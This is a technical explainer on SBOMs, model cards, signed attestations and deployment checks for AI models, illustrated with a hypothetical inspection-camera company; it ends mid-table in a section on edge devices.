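Most SBOMs use one of two formats, CycloneDX or SPDX, and both can now describe models and datasets. The standards body Ecma International adopted CycloneDX 1.7 in December 2025, and its *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) lists machine-learning models among the things the format can describe.

CycloneDX treats a model as one component and a dataset as another. Each has a label, and the model's entry refers to the dataset by that label. Earlier models go in a list of ancestors. The camera company's entry could look like this, with invented names and hashes:

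```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "components": [
    {
      "bom-ref": "camera-weights",
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "publisher": "Lineview",
      "name": "inspect-2gb",
      "version": "4.2",
      "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "b6c3..." } ],
      "pedigree": { "ancestors": [
        { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "inspect-6gb",
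          "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "3d90..." } ] },
        { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "open-base-3b",
          "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "77ae..." } ] }
      ] },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "task": "defect description",
          "datasets": [ { "ref": "part-photos" } ]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "bom-ref": "part-photos",
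      "type": "data",
      "name": "Factory part photographs",
      "version": "2026-05",
      "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "c815..." } ]
    }
  ]
}
```

If the laboratory later reports a backdoor in `open-base-3b`, an engineer can find this release by searching for that name or the hash 77ae... The same kind of search works for the image library.

The format follows the example in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*, which describes a fictional text-to-speech model, but the hashes are an addition. CycloneDX's example identifies the training data by a name, a web address and the version "SNAPSHOT". Whoever controls that address could replace the data without changing the SBOM. A company that copies the example will produce a valid record that doesn't tie the model to a particular dataset.

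SPDX 3 stores the same facts as a graph. The model is an AIPackage, the dataset is a DatasetPackage, and a separate statement of type `trainedOn` connects them. If the company trains five models on the same photographs, it can describe the photographs once and connect them to each model. A search can then start from the dataset and find every model trained on it.

SPDX's *AI* and *Dataset* specifications both require exactly one declared licence and one concluded licence for each item. The declared licence is the one the publisher states, and the concluded licence is the one the SBOM's author believes applies after investigating. But ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a third-party guide, gives a minimum count of zero for the descriptive fields on a model's limitations, type and energy use, so a valid SPDX record can leave them all empty.

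SPDX and CycloneDX are both still changing. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the release candidate revises the AI and dataset sections and raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76. CycloneDX issued its first guide to bills of materials for AI in March 2026 and has announced version 2.0. The camera company can choose either, since CISA advises recipients to accept any widely used format.

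### What the G7 agencies ask for

A format defines fields but does not specify which ones an author should fill in. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group addressed this in *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies published with the European Commission. Its voluntary list has 50 elements in seven clusters, and the group describes it as an addition to the ordinary SBOM.

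| Cluster | Elements | What the camera company would enter |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the SBOM, when, with which tool, and the author's signature |
| System-level properties | 9 | The camera's components, and how photographs move between them |
| Models | 13 | The 2 GB model's hash, producer, lineage, training and licence |
| Datasets properties | 10 | The name, hash, origin and sensitivity of the photographs |
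| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the model needs to run |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and where to find known flaws |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to attack, uptime and response time |

A customer can confirm a few of these points from the files on the camera, but not those that concern events in someone else's data centre a year earlier.

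| G7 element | What a customer can check | What the customer has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | All of it, by hashing the file | Nothing |
| Model producer | Whether the signer's identity matches the name | That other named producers took part |
| Model properties | Architecture and size, from the model's files | Training settings that leave no mark in the files |
| Lineage, in the model description | Whether the named base model exists | That this model descends from it |
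| Training properties | Very little | The methods and their order |
| Model licence | The licence text | That the producer had the right to grant it |
| Dataset hash | A copy of the dataset, if the customer can get one | That the training used this dataset |
| Dataset provenance | Published sources, in part | How the producer collected and labelled the data |
| Dataset sensitivity | A copy of the dataset, if the customer can get one | That the producer looked for personal data |

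The G7 group borrowed its definition of the model hash from ordinary software, so it defines the hash as that of an executable file, then gives the weights, the model file or "other model related artifacts" as examples. Two SBOM authors could therefore hash different files and both follow the guideline. The camera company's entry covers only `weights.bin`, so the company should also list the configuration, tokenizer and prompt template as components with their own hashes. The single hash that the OMS tool computes for the whole folder is less suitable, because an ordinary SBOM checker hashes one file at a time and could not reproduce it.

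CISA's definition of a dependency also makes it difficult to record a model's lineage. The July document defines a dependency as a component that another component needs in order to operate. The cameras run without the laboratory's 6 GB file, so on a literal reading the base model is not a dependency. The G7 group widens the definition to include a component "largely derived from" another, which fits models much better. It also allows several producers for one model, whereas CISA asks for only one per component. The laboratory and the camera company can therefore both be listed, but unless the laboratory has signed something itself, the camera company is the one claiming that the laboratory was a producer.

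The G7 list has both a hash and a set of descriptive fields for datasets. The hash is stronger, but the guideline's only example is a hash over "the dataset file", and many datasets are not one file. If its training set consisted of 40,000 photographs, the company could hash each one, put the hashes in a list and record the hash of the list, as OMS does for model files. A dataset of web addresses is harder, because the pictures at those addresses can change while the hash of the list stays the same.

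The factory will probably never see the photographs, some of which may show a competitor's parts. The hash is still worth recording because it commits the company to one set of files. If an auditor asks for the photographs in two years, the company cannot swap in a tidier set unnoticed. Proving that the training used those files is a separate problem.

Several G7 elements may contain a link instead of the information. For training properties, the suggested entry is a link to documentation such as a model card. A signature on the SBOM then covers the link but not the page it points to, so the company could rewrite the page and the signature would remain valid. CycloneDX lets an author record a hash of the linked content beside the link, and the company should do so for anything a customer might rely on.

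The list's 50 elements also include none specifically for how accurately the model does its job, a surprising omission for a buyer of inspection cameras. The performance cluster covers security and operation, so accuracy has to go under the general description of the model's capabilities. The examples of lineage include fine-tuning and distillation (training one model on another's output) but not quantization. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI expects the list to change as AI develops, and accuracy and quantization would be reasonable additions.

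### What goes in a model card

The model card is where accuracy usually appears. As Erfan, Ryan and Rahman recount in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026), Mitchell and colleagues introduced the card in 2019 as a structured document for a model's details, intended uses, test conditions and limitations. On Hugging Face it has become a text file with two parts. A short header contains named fields in YAML, a simple format that software can read. Below it, the publisher can write anything. An extract for the cameras might read:

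```
---
license: apache-2.0
base_model: example-lab/open-base-3b
datasets:
  - lineview/part-photos
---
# Lineview Inspect 4.2 (2 GB)

The model is intended to describe visible cracks in cast metal parts lit by the camera's own light. It should not be the only basis for deciding that a part is safe.

Test results: this 2 GB model found 194 of 200 cracked parts (97%).
The 6 GB model it was made from found 196 (98%).

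Limits: we have not tested wet or oily parts.
```

A search tool can use the header to find every model that names `open-base-3b` as its base, but it cannot easily use the sentence about oily parts, which may matter more to the factory.

The card gives the 2 GB model its own result instead of reusing the 6 GB model's score. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that a publisher who modifies someone else's model could refer to the original safety document but not copy it word for word, and would have to repeat the safety tests after any significant change. The retesting requirement depends on what counts as significant. Quantization alters almost every weight, so the camera company would do well to assume that it qualifies.

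The raw counts also let a reader estimate the uncertainty in the detection rate. With 194 successes in 200 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 94% to 99%, so a factory that repeats the test on its own parts and gets 95% has not shown that the company misreported its result. If the card gave only "97%", without the number of trials, the factory could not make that judgement.

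### How complete the cards are

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found model cards for only 67% of the models on Hugging Face. Across about 1.25 million cards, the median length was roughly 238 words, which leaves little room to describe training data, test conditions and limits.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) checked which topics 100 Hugging Face model cards covered. More than 90% had some information on the model's architecture, test metrics and computing needs. Roughly 65% mentioned safety tests, and about 60% mentioned uses the model was not meant for, often superficially. The sample is much smaller than the roughly 32,000 cards in Liang and colleagues' earlier study, but it shows why software struggles to process model cards. The 100 cards used 947 different section names, and usage information alone appeared under 97 of them.

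Estimates of how many model makers name their training data vary widely. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) and *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) cite figures from earlier studies, while Erfan and colleagues made their own count.

| Source of the figure | Models counted | Share that name training data |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier study, cited in *When Models Meet Users* | 159,000 | 14% |
| An earlier study, cited in *Don't Trust the Label* | Hugging Face as a whole | 7.1% |
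| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with more than 100 downloads | 39.4% |

The choice of models probably explains much of the difference. Hugging Face hosts huge numbers of experiments that nobody else uses, and their makers have little reason to document them. The 39% figure is the most relevant for a company choosing a base model, but it still means that most of the models people download do not name a dataset in machine-readable form.

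A name may not be enough to find the dataset either. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected 12,514 different dataset references from model cards but could match only 10,193 (about 81%) to a dataset on Hugging Face. Some references lacked the name of the account that published the data.

Licences are easier to check, because the licence text is either in the repository or missing. Jewitt and colleagues examined 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause), which let people reuse a work if they pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. For 95.8% of the models, the repository lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. The camera company's card lists `apache-2.0`, but the company's lawyers should look for the licence file because,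 as *Don't Trust the Label* notes, the label is only what the publisher entered.

Most of these studies check whether a publisher filled in a field. Far fewer test whether the entry is true, which would require rerunning evaluations or inspecting training records that outsiders seldom have. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) addresses a narrower question by auditing 198 repositories of quantized models, the kind that edge devices run.

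### What automatic generators can and cannot fill in

Few companies want to write an SBOM for AI by hand, so several groups have built generators. Erfan and colleagues used one from OWASP, a software security non-profit, to produce records for 97,940 Hugging Face models. The tool also scores each record's completeness out of 100, and the average was 54.3.

That average makes the records look about half complete, which is too generous. The tool gives 20 points for basic structure, 20 for metadata, 20 for identification and licence, 30 for model-card information and 10 for links. It then takes off 5% if five or more important fields are missing, with larger deductions for critical ones. The generator writes the basic structure itself, so every model gets those 20 points. A model with the lowest result seen in every category would score:

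20 × 1.00 + 20 × 0.40 + 20 × 0.715 + 30 × 0.06 + 10 × 0.50 = 49.1

49.1 × 0.95 = 46.6

That matches the lowest score in the study, so a nearly undocumented model still scores about 47. The best score was 68.7. The average in the model-card category, which covers most of what a customer would want to know, was 19.5%.

The results for individual fields are more informative, though some reflect the tool more than the models.

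| Field | Share of 97,940 records |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description beyond a placeholder | 0.2% (211 records) |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Test metrics | 0% |

The zeros almost certainly arose because the generator failed to find the information or had nowhere to put it, not because no publisher describes a use or reports a test. More than 90% of the cards that Mamirov and colleagues read covered test metrics. The count of 211 meaningful descriptions may have a similar cause, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may influence the results. A company that buys a generated record should therefore treat an empty field as a reason to read the card, not as evidence that the maker failed to disclose the information.

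Makers who document one thing probably tend to document others. In these figures, 49% of models with both a named dataset and a linked paper had an entry for technical limitations, compared with 7% of models with neither. The camera company can therefore use a missing dataset name as a quick warning sign when it compares base models.

Language models can fill some of the gaps by reading free text. *AIGen* (2026) combines records from a company's training software with text from a language model to produce SPDX files. In a trial on eight projects, it was accurate on structured fields and weaker on prose. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) had a language model write entire model cards from the data in a model's repository, and counted how many more sections the language model left empty when it lacked one type of data. That count does not show whether the completed sections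 are correct, so an engineer who signs such a card without reading it vouches for text that nobody has checked.

All of these tools start from what the maker has already written or stored. Vandendriessche and colleagues point out that ALOHA, an earlier generator for Hugging Face models, has the same limit because it relies on the uploaded model matching the training its maker describes. Their system, AIBoMGen, records the training as it happens. A developer submits a dataset, a starting model and settings to a platform that somebody else runs. The platform trains the model in a fixed environment, hashes the inputs and outputs, writes a CycloneDX record and signs it. The developer cannot run their own code there, because that code could falsify the record.

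In tests, AIBoMGen detected unauthorised changes to all of the recorded files and added little to the training time. But it is a prototype that supports only classification and regression (predicting a category or a number) in Google's TensorFlow software, so the camera company could not use it to fine-tune a model that writes notes about photographs. Customers also have to trust whoever runs the platform. The operator knows which files went into the training but not where the developer got them, so a dataset named "factory photographs" could contain pictures taken from a competitor's website.

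### How to attach the record to the model

An SBOM in a separate file has the same weakness as a loose model card, which anyone can copy and put beside different weights. An attestation closes that gap. If the camera company stores its model in a registry, its release workflow can run:

```
cosign attest --type cyclonedx \
  --predicate camera-model.cdx.json "$MODEL"
```

Here `$MODEL` is the model's address in the registry, including its hash. Cosign builds an in-toto statement with that hash as the subject and the whole SBOM as the claim. It signs the statement in the same way as it signs a file, and stores the result in the registry beside the model. A customer then runs:

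```
cosign verify-attestation --type cyclonedx \
  --certificate-identity "$IDENTITY" \
  --certificate-oidc-issuer "$ISSUER" "$MODEL"
```

Verification fails if somebody copies the attestation to another model, because the subject no longer matches, or edits the SBOM, because the signature is no longer valid. An attacker can still copy the SBOM into a new attestation for malicious weights and sign it, so the customer has to pin the company's identity here too.

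Cosign does not compare the hashes inside the SBOM with the model. If an automated release script picks up last month's SBOM, which is an easy mistake to make, Cosign will still attach it to this month's model and sign it. Verification will succeed even though the SBOM gives a different hash for the weights. To catch this, the customer's software should compare the hash in the verified SBOM with the hash of `weights.bin`.

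The company can distribute the card in the same way, by recording its hash in the SBOM or giving it its own attestation. It could also put the card in the model folder and let the OMS signature cover it, but then it would have to sign the whole model again to correct a spelling mistake. With a separate attestation, the company can issue a corrected card without changing the signature on the weights. For a factory that receives updates on a memory stick, the company can use `cosign attest-blob`, which creates an attestation for a single file and saves it as a file to include on the stick.

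Attaching documents by hash is possible because the customer has the model. A factory that runs a model on its own camera, for example, can compute the hash itself. People who use a model over the internet can't. *Silent Updates* (2026) looked for a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in its maker's evaluation document, and found no documented method at any of the providers it examined. Some providers give the model an exact version name, but the customer has to trust that the name is accurate.

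### What a signature adds to a claim

If the company copied the 97% figure from the 6 GB version and never tested the 2 GB one, the signed card would still verify, because the checks establish only who signed it and for which model. CISA likewise says that a signature does not establish an SBOM's accuracy or completeness. Those need other kinds of assurance, which the July document does not cover.

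Vandendriessche and colleagues describe model cards without cryptographic verification or outside oversight as "self-declared statements rather than verifiable evidence". A signed card is still a self-declared statement, but the signature is stronger evidence when the signer was in a position to know the facts. AIBoMGen's platform can attest to the files that went into a training run because it carried out the run. The camera company can vouch for its own fine-tuning, but it can only repeat what the laboratory published about the base model's training data.

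An SBOM can show this difference. CycloneDX has fields for who made a claim, the evidence for it and any counter-claims, so the company could attribute the statement about the base model's data to the laboratory. CISA also wants SBOM authors to state whether missing information is unknown to them or whether they are withholding it. Listing the base model's training data as "unknown" is more useful to a customer than giving a dataset name that an engineer guessed from a blog post.

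A signed document can still be false, but the signature lets others hold its author responsible for false claims. CISA defines the SBOM signature as one "attributable to the SBOM author". If a factory discovers that the 2 GB model finds only 80% of cracks, it can show that the company signed the card for exactly this model, and use the log to show when. The company cannot claim that a distributor altered the figure or that the card belonged to another version. It could claim that somebody had taken over its signing account, but it would then have to explain why it had not noticed the log entries. An unsigned web page is much weaker evidence, because the company can edit it after the complaint arrives.

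The threat only works if somebody can find out that the claim is false. A factory can discover a poor detection rate by testing cracked parts, so the company has good reason to be careful with that number. The factory is much less likely to discover that the company left 5,000 photographs out of its description of the training data. A signature therefore does least to deter false claims that a customer cannot check.

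Vague wording weakens the threat further, because nobody can hold a company to "high accuracy in industrial settings", even if the claim is signed. If the company instead states "found 194 of 200 cracked parts" and gives the hash of the test photographs, an auditor with access to those photographs can repeat the test and show whether the claim is wrong. A buyer with any influence over the contract should ask for claims this specific, and for either the test photographs or an independent tester who may see them.

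## Where in the deployment pipeline are signatures and records checked?

A signature on the camera model offers protection only if a program verifies it and can refuse the files. The company can run such a program at several points between the job that produces the 2 GB model and the server that sends it to 10,000 cameras. Each point needs a policy listing the permitted signers and required records, and a rule for what happens when a check fails.

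Suppose the company also runs the model in its own data centre, where customers can try it on their photographs before buying cameras. A sensible set of gates might then be as follows.

| Gate | What the software checks | Policy | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build job | The signature on the model going in, and the records coming out | Named suppliers, and the records that every build must produce | The job stops and publishes nothing |
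| Registry upload | The model's build record | The expected source repository and build system | The registry rejects the upload |
| Promotion from test to production | The build record, SBOM and signed test results for one hash | Release criteria, such as a minimum detection rate | The model stays in the test registry |
| Cluster admission | The signature, SBOM and licence | Permitted signers and licences | The model does not start |
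| Download by the update server | The hash of the arriving files, and the promotion job's signature | The hash approved at promotion | The server keeps offering the previous release |

CoSAI recommends that users verify a model as close as possible to the moment of use, ideally both after downloading it and just before loading it into memory. Checks earlier in the pipeline are still useful because they can cover long records that a device such as a camera has no reason to store, and because the engineers who can fix a problem see the failure.

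### The build job

The company's build job converts the 6 GB model into the 2 GB one. The company can record how this was done using Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework for build provenance. An SLSA record is an in-toto statement that gives the hash of the output, the system that built it and the build settings. SLSA's *Build* documentation defines levels based on how hard the record is to forge.

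| Level | What the build needs | What tampering it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None |
| 1 | A record of how the build ran, which may be unsigned | None, though it helps to catch mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that writes and signs the record | Changes after the build |
| 3 | A platform that also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Changes during the build by other users of the platform, or by someone with stolen credentials |

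Level 3 still relies on an honest platform operator. It also cannot make a compromised conversion tool safe. If the company's own repository specifies such a tool, the platform will run it and sign an accurate record of the run.

The verification guide in SLSA's *Build* documentation explains how a gate should use the record. For the camera model, the software would:

1. verify the record's signature against a list of trusted build platforms, which also gives the highest level the company credits to each;
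2. compare the hash in the record with the hash of the model;
3. compare the source repository and the build settings with the expected values, and reject any setting it does not recognise.

Without the last step, somebody who can start a build but cannot edit the repository could run the official conversion job on a different input model and get a correctly signed result. But SLSA does not require a complete list of inputs, so a valid record may omit the 6 GB model. The company can close this gap by writing that model's hash into a configuration file in the repository and having the job refuse any other input, so that changing the input requires an edit that reviewers can see.

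A training job needs a longer record, in which Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) include the training scripts, the software versions, a hash of settings such as the learning rate and random seeds, the processor type, and the hashes of the output files. Without the output hashes, a later gate could not connect the record to a particular model.

Open-source tools can fail a build when a record is missing. Help Net Security's *Chainloop* (2026) describes one in which the security team writes a contract listing what each build must provide. A build that stops producing an SBOM no longer satisfies the contract. Another tool, Witness, wraps the build command, signs a record of its inputs and outputs, and checks that record against a signed policy. If a check fails, Witness returns an error that can stop the job. The Witness tutorial signs the record and the policy with the same key, which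 is fine for a demonstration. In production, as Help Net Security's *Witness* (2026) points out, anyone who stole that key could forge both.

Attackers also target the build job itself. In March 2026, attackers with stolen credentials inserted malicious code under 76 of the 77 version tags of an automated build step that runs Trivy, a widely used security scanner. The code stole passwords and keys from pipelines that ran the scan, according to GitLab's Japanese-language post *3月のサプライチェーン攻撃から学ぶパイプラインセキュリティ* (2026). The attackers then used credentials from one victim, the AI software project LiteLLM, to publish two versions of it with a backdoor.

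If the camera company had kept a Cosign key in that job, the thieves could have taken it. Keyless signing would have left no key to steal, but malicious code could still have requested a certificate while the job was running, if the job had permission to sign. GitLab, which sells pipeline controls, recommends fetching build tools by hash rather than by tag. The company could also sign in a separate job that runs no outside tools.

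Support for these signatures and records is uneven. GitLab's *SLSA provenance specification* labels its SLSA records experimental and not ready for production. An October 2026 conference abstract (OpenSSF, 2026) reports that SLSA, in-toto and SBOM practices still don't cover AI models. It lists unsigned models and unverifiable training environments among the gaps in a working pipeline.

### Registry upload and promotion

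SLSA recommends checking build records at upload wherever possible, because a single check then benefits everyone who uses the registry. This check does not help if an intruder later takes over the registry or alters the model on its way to the user. CoSAI suggests that model hubs also reject uploads that have incomplete signatures or contain files that are not on the signed list.

A public registry may not be able to reject every upload that lacks a record. The Python Package Index (PyPI), which distributes most Python software, shows a warning when only some files in a release have attestations, or when a project that used to supply them stops. It also warns when a release comes from a different repository or workflow than the previous one. Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026) reports that PyPI does not treat a release without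 attestations as necessarily malicious, since many older projects never set them up. The camera company's own registry has no such older projects, so the company can reject incomplete uploads.

Promotion means copying a tested release to the place where production systems fetch it. The company should copy the exact files it tested rather than rebuild them, so that the test results still apply. The Kubernetes project, whose open-source software runs containers on clusters of computers, works this way. Its promotion tool copies images from test registries to production, signs them with Cosign and generates SLSA records, according to Kubernetes' *The Invisible Rewrite* (2026).

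That signature shows that an image went through the official promotion process, but not how it was built. Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) says few users check the build records themselves, because they would need to know the right builder, signer and repository for every project. Kubernetes addresses this with a verification summary, a type of attestation that SLSA defines. A verifier checks the build records against a policy and signs the result, so anyone who trusts the verifier can rely on that result without seeing the records.

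This arrangement suits the camera company. Its promotion job can examine the build record, the SBOM and the results on 200 cracked parts, then sign one summary for the update server to check. But the promotion job also becomes the most valuable target for attackers, because whoever controls it can approve any model.

### How an admission controller checks a model

Kubernetes starts work in units called pods, each made up of one or more containers. An admission controller decides whether the cluster may create a pod. Kyverno and Sigstore's policy-controller are two that can verify signatures. With a signed image, the check goes like this:

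1. A person or a deployment tool asks the cluster to create a pod.
2. Kubernetes passes the request to the admission controller before it creates anything.
3. The controller extracts the image references from the request. Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy* does this automatically for pods.
4. It fetches the signatures and attestations from the registry and verifies them against the keys or identities in the policy.
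5. It accepts or refuses the request. If it refuses, the pod never exists.

The controller verifies the signature on the manifest without reading the model's 2 GB of weights. The software that later downloads the image checks each part against that manifest. The pod has to name the image by its hash, because a tag could be changed to point to a different image between the check and the download.

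The model also has to be in an OCI image or a similar artifact. ModelPack, a specification from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), standardises this packaging. According to CNCF (2025), it treats the model's files as opaque data, so a program can package a model in any format without parsing it. RamaLama, a tool for running models in containers, puts a GGUF file (a common format for quantized language models) inside an ordinary image. Kubernetes can attach such an image to a pod as a read-only folder, called an image volume, so the company can update the model separately from the program that runs it.

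The camera company's policy might be to admit a model only if its image comes from the production registry, the pod names the image by hash, the release workflow signed both the image and its CycloneDX SBOM, and the SBOM lists the model under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence.

In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) built almost exactly this policy for Kyverno, using a stored key instead of a workflow identity. In an October 2026 run, the cluster admitted one correct pod and refused six faulty ones, each under the rule it broke. The refused pods included one with an unsigned model, one with a model signed by an unknown party and one with a model that had no SBOM. The cluster also refused a model signed with the trusted key, because its SBOM declared a GPL licence that the policy did not allow.

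The licence rule, as Mikhalev prints it, accepts an SBOM if at least one model in it has a permitted licence, even if another model has a forbidden one. The rule would also not check the base models that the camera company lists as ancestors, although a base model's licence may restrict what the company can do with its own version. A stricter rule would require a permitted licence for every model and every ancestor.

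Listing permitted licences is safer than listing forbidden ones, as the example in Alauda's *License Compliance Verification* does. A misspelled licence name would pass a check against forbidden licences but fail one against permitted licences.

### Models that arrive after the admission check

Many clusters store models outside container images. In KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes, a helper program called the storage initializer often downloads the model from object storage (cloud storage for large files, such as Amazon S3) or from a hub such as Hugging Face. It does this when the pod starts, after the admission controller has approved the pod.

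*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) compares KServe's four delivery paths and times three of them. The times below are for a 140 GB model, measured from pod creation to first prediction.

| Delivery path | What fetches the model | Can an admission check tie it to the delivered bytes? | First start | Later start on the same machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
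| Modelcar: the model's image runs as a container beside the model server | Container runtime | Yes | 77 minutes | 15.8 seconds |
| Image volume | Kubernetes, through the container runtime | Yes | 76 minutes | 11.7 seconds |
| Image fetched by the storage initializer | Storage initializer | No | Not measured | Not measured |
| Object storage or a hub | Storage initializer | No | 39 minutes (from object storage) | 41 minutes (from object storage) |

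With a modelcar or an image volume, the pod request contains an image reference that the controller can verify, and the container runtime then fetches exactly that image. With the storage initializer, the request contains only text, such as the address of a storage folder. The controller could check the folder's contents at that point, but the initializer downloads the files later, and somebody could replace them in between. Moving the model into an image does not help if the initializer still downloads it, as the third row shows.

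Kliukovkin's rule is to check a model at admission if the admission controller can verify the reference to it, and otherwise to check it where the data arrives. For models in object storage or on a hub, the check belongs in the storage initializer. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe add this check, which would compare the download with an expected hash, verify an OMS signature, or do both. The alternative is to repackage the model with ModelPack or KitOps, a tool that produces signed model packages, and deliver it as an image volume.

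Checking a large model might slow its download too much. Kliukovkin timed hashing the files as they arrived and hashing them in a separate pass afterwards.

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during download | 190.4 s (+0.05%) | 2,219.8 s (under 0.1% difference) |
| Hash after download | 203.6 s (+7.0%) | 3,406.8 s (+53.4%) |

Hashing the model during the download adds almost no time, because the processor can hash data faster than the disk and network deliver it. Hashing in a separate pass afterwards adds almost 20 minutes for a 140 GB model. The test machine had 32 GB of memory, so it had to read nearly the whole model from disk a second time. Kliukovkin did not measure signature verification, so these figures exclude it.

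The test ran on a single virtual machine that also hosted the storage server, so it left out real network delays. The "weights" were random data alongside a tiny working model, which is a fair substitute for timing a transfer but excludes the time a real language model takes to load. Kliukovkin also wrote two of the delivery paths, image volumes and fetching by the initializer, and the proposal for the new check. Kliukovkin discloses this in the paper, and the measurements are public for others to repeat.

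KServe has adopted the image volume path. The proposed check and the other new path were under review when Kliukovkin wrote, and as of early December 2026 there was no public sign that KServe had accepted either. A company that serves models from object storage therefore cannot assume that KServe verifies them.

### What the model-validation-operator adds

A separate Sigstore project, the model-validation-operator, can already verify model files inside a cluster if they are in a folder that the pod can read, such as a shared disk. In the procedure described in Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, an engineer labels the pod and writes a short configuration that specifies the expected signer and the locations of the model and its OMS signature. When the cluster creates a pod with that label, the operator inserts a container that runs first and verifies the model. If verification fails,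 the main program does not start.

The operator's check hashes the model's actual files, which an ordinary image check does not do. It depends on the pod's label, and adding the label to a running pod has no effect. An engineer could skip the check by forgetting the label, so the company should pair the operator with an admission rule that refuses any model-serving pod without it. Kliukovkin notes that the operator has no built-in support for KServe's storage addresses or download step. Sigstore introduced the operator as alpha software and listed support for models in OCI registries as future work.

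### When a check fails or a signature is missing

Suppose an intruder gains control of the storage folder that holds the camera model and replaces the weights. The old signature no longer matches, so verification would fail. But the intruder can probably delete the signature too, because it is in the same folder. If the policy is to verify a signature only when there is one, the altered model then passes as an unsigned model, and the policy gives no protection against this intruder.

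Kliukovkin's proposed strict mode fails closed, meaning that it refuses to start the model after any failure, including a missing signature, a crashed verifier or an unreachable source of trusted keys. The same choice arises when an admission controller does not respond. An example in Kyverno's documentation allows 30 seconds for an answer and sets the failure policy to `Fail`, so Kubernetes refuses the pod if none arrives. With the other setting, `Ignore`, an attacker who could crash the controller could get anything admitted.

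If checks fail closed, an intruder who cannot run a malicious model can still delete signatures and stop good models from starting. Kliukovkin accepts that risk. Failing closed is an easy choice for the company's public demonstration, where an outage does little harm. In a factory, a stopped inspection system may halt the production line, so the company should keep the last verified release available before it turns on strict checks.

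In warning mode, the system reports the problem but still starts the model. This is useful for a few weeks while a company finds out which existing models lack signatures. Kliukovkin proposes it as a temporary stage that provides no security, and would let administrators move to strict checks one team at a time. Only cluster-wide administrators could relax the rule for a team, so that a careless team could not switch off its own protection.

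### The interval between check and use

A file can change after it passes a check and before a program reads it. In KServe, the verified model would be in a folder that several containers in the pod can share. A malicious container running alongside the model server, or an administrator who can run commands inside the pod, could alter it there. Kliukovkin's design gives the server read-only access to the folder, which reduces the risk but does not restrict the other containers.

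Restarts can stretch the interval between verification and loading to weeks. If only the model server crashes, Kubernetes restarts it without running the initializer again, so the server reloads the same folder without a new check. The model-validation-operator has a prototype mode that rechecks the files while the pod runs. CoSAI's advice to verify just before loading would also help if the server itself did the check each time it started.

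Monitoring can also catch a cluster that has gradually come to run models nobody meant to deploy. Google Cloud describes a tool, k8s-aibom, that lists the AI components running in a cluster and lets engineers compare successive lists. Because it only lists components that are already running, it can supplement an admission check but not replace one.

### What carries over to a factory cluster

Some of the company's customers might run the model on a gateway, a cluster of one to three small computers beside the production line. Kliukovkin's finding about which paths an admission check can cover also applies there, because it depends on which program fetches the model and when. Tolerating missing signatures is just as dangerous on a gateway. Edge platforms also have their own download tools. Intel's *Release Notes* (2026) describe a service that downloads models and can quantize some of them,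 and an admission controller would not check the files that such a service fetches later.

The timings are less applicable here. For a 2 GB model, a later start took 11.5 seconds with an image volume and 30.0 seconds from object storage, a much smaller gap than at 140 GB. But those tests used a fast local connection. Over a connection as slow as the cameras' 5 megabits per second, avoiding repeat downloads is reason enough to keep a copy on the gateway.

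The 53% penalty for hashing after the download would mostly disappear. If the gateway reads its disk at 100 megabytes per second, a second pass over 2 GB takes about 20 seconds, which is very little compared with a download of almost an hour. The company can choose whichever method is simpler to build.

Image volumes may not work with older software, because they became stable in Kubernetes only in version 1.36 and also need a recent container runtime. *KEP-4639*, the Kubernetes design document for the feature, also assumes that the cluster can reach a registry. Mikhalev's test shows how isolated sites can provide one. The images, signatures and policy entered the cluster as one signed file, and a registry inside the cluster then served them. With a stored public key, the admission controller needs no connection to Sigstore's services.

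The biggest difference is physical access. Kliukovkin's design trusts the machine that runs the model, its administrators and its container software. That is reasonable in a data centre, but a factory gateway is as exposed as the cameras, and anyone who rewrites its disk can change both the model and the admission policy.

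## How does an edge device check a model update, with or without a network?

A camera can check the signature on a model without contacting any server, because the signature bundle holds the certificate and the proof that the signature is in the log. Checking whether a validly signed model is still the current one is harder. In a rollback attack, somebody offers a device an old release that has known flaws but a genuine signature.

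### What the camera must hold

| Item | Where it comes from | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted root (the public keys that everything else depends on) | The company installs it at the factory | The camera cannot tell a genuine certificate from a home-made one |
| Expected signer | The company builds it into the firmware | The camera accepts a valid signature by anybody |
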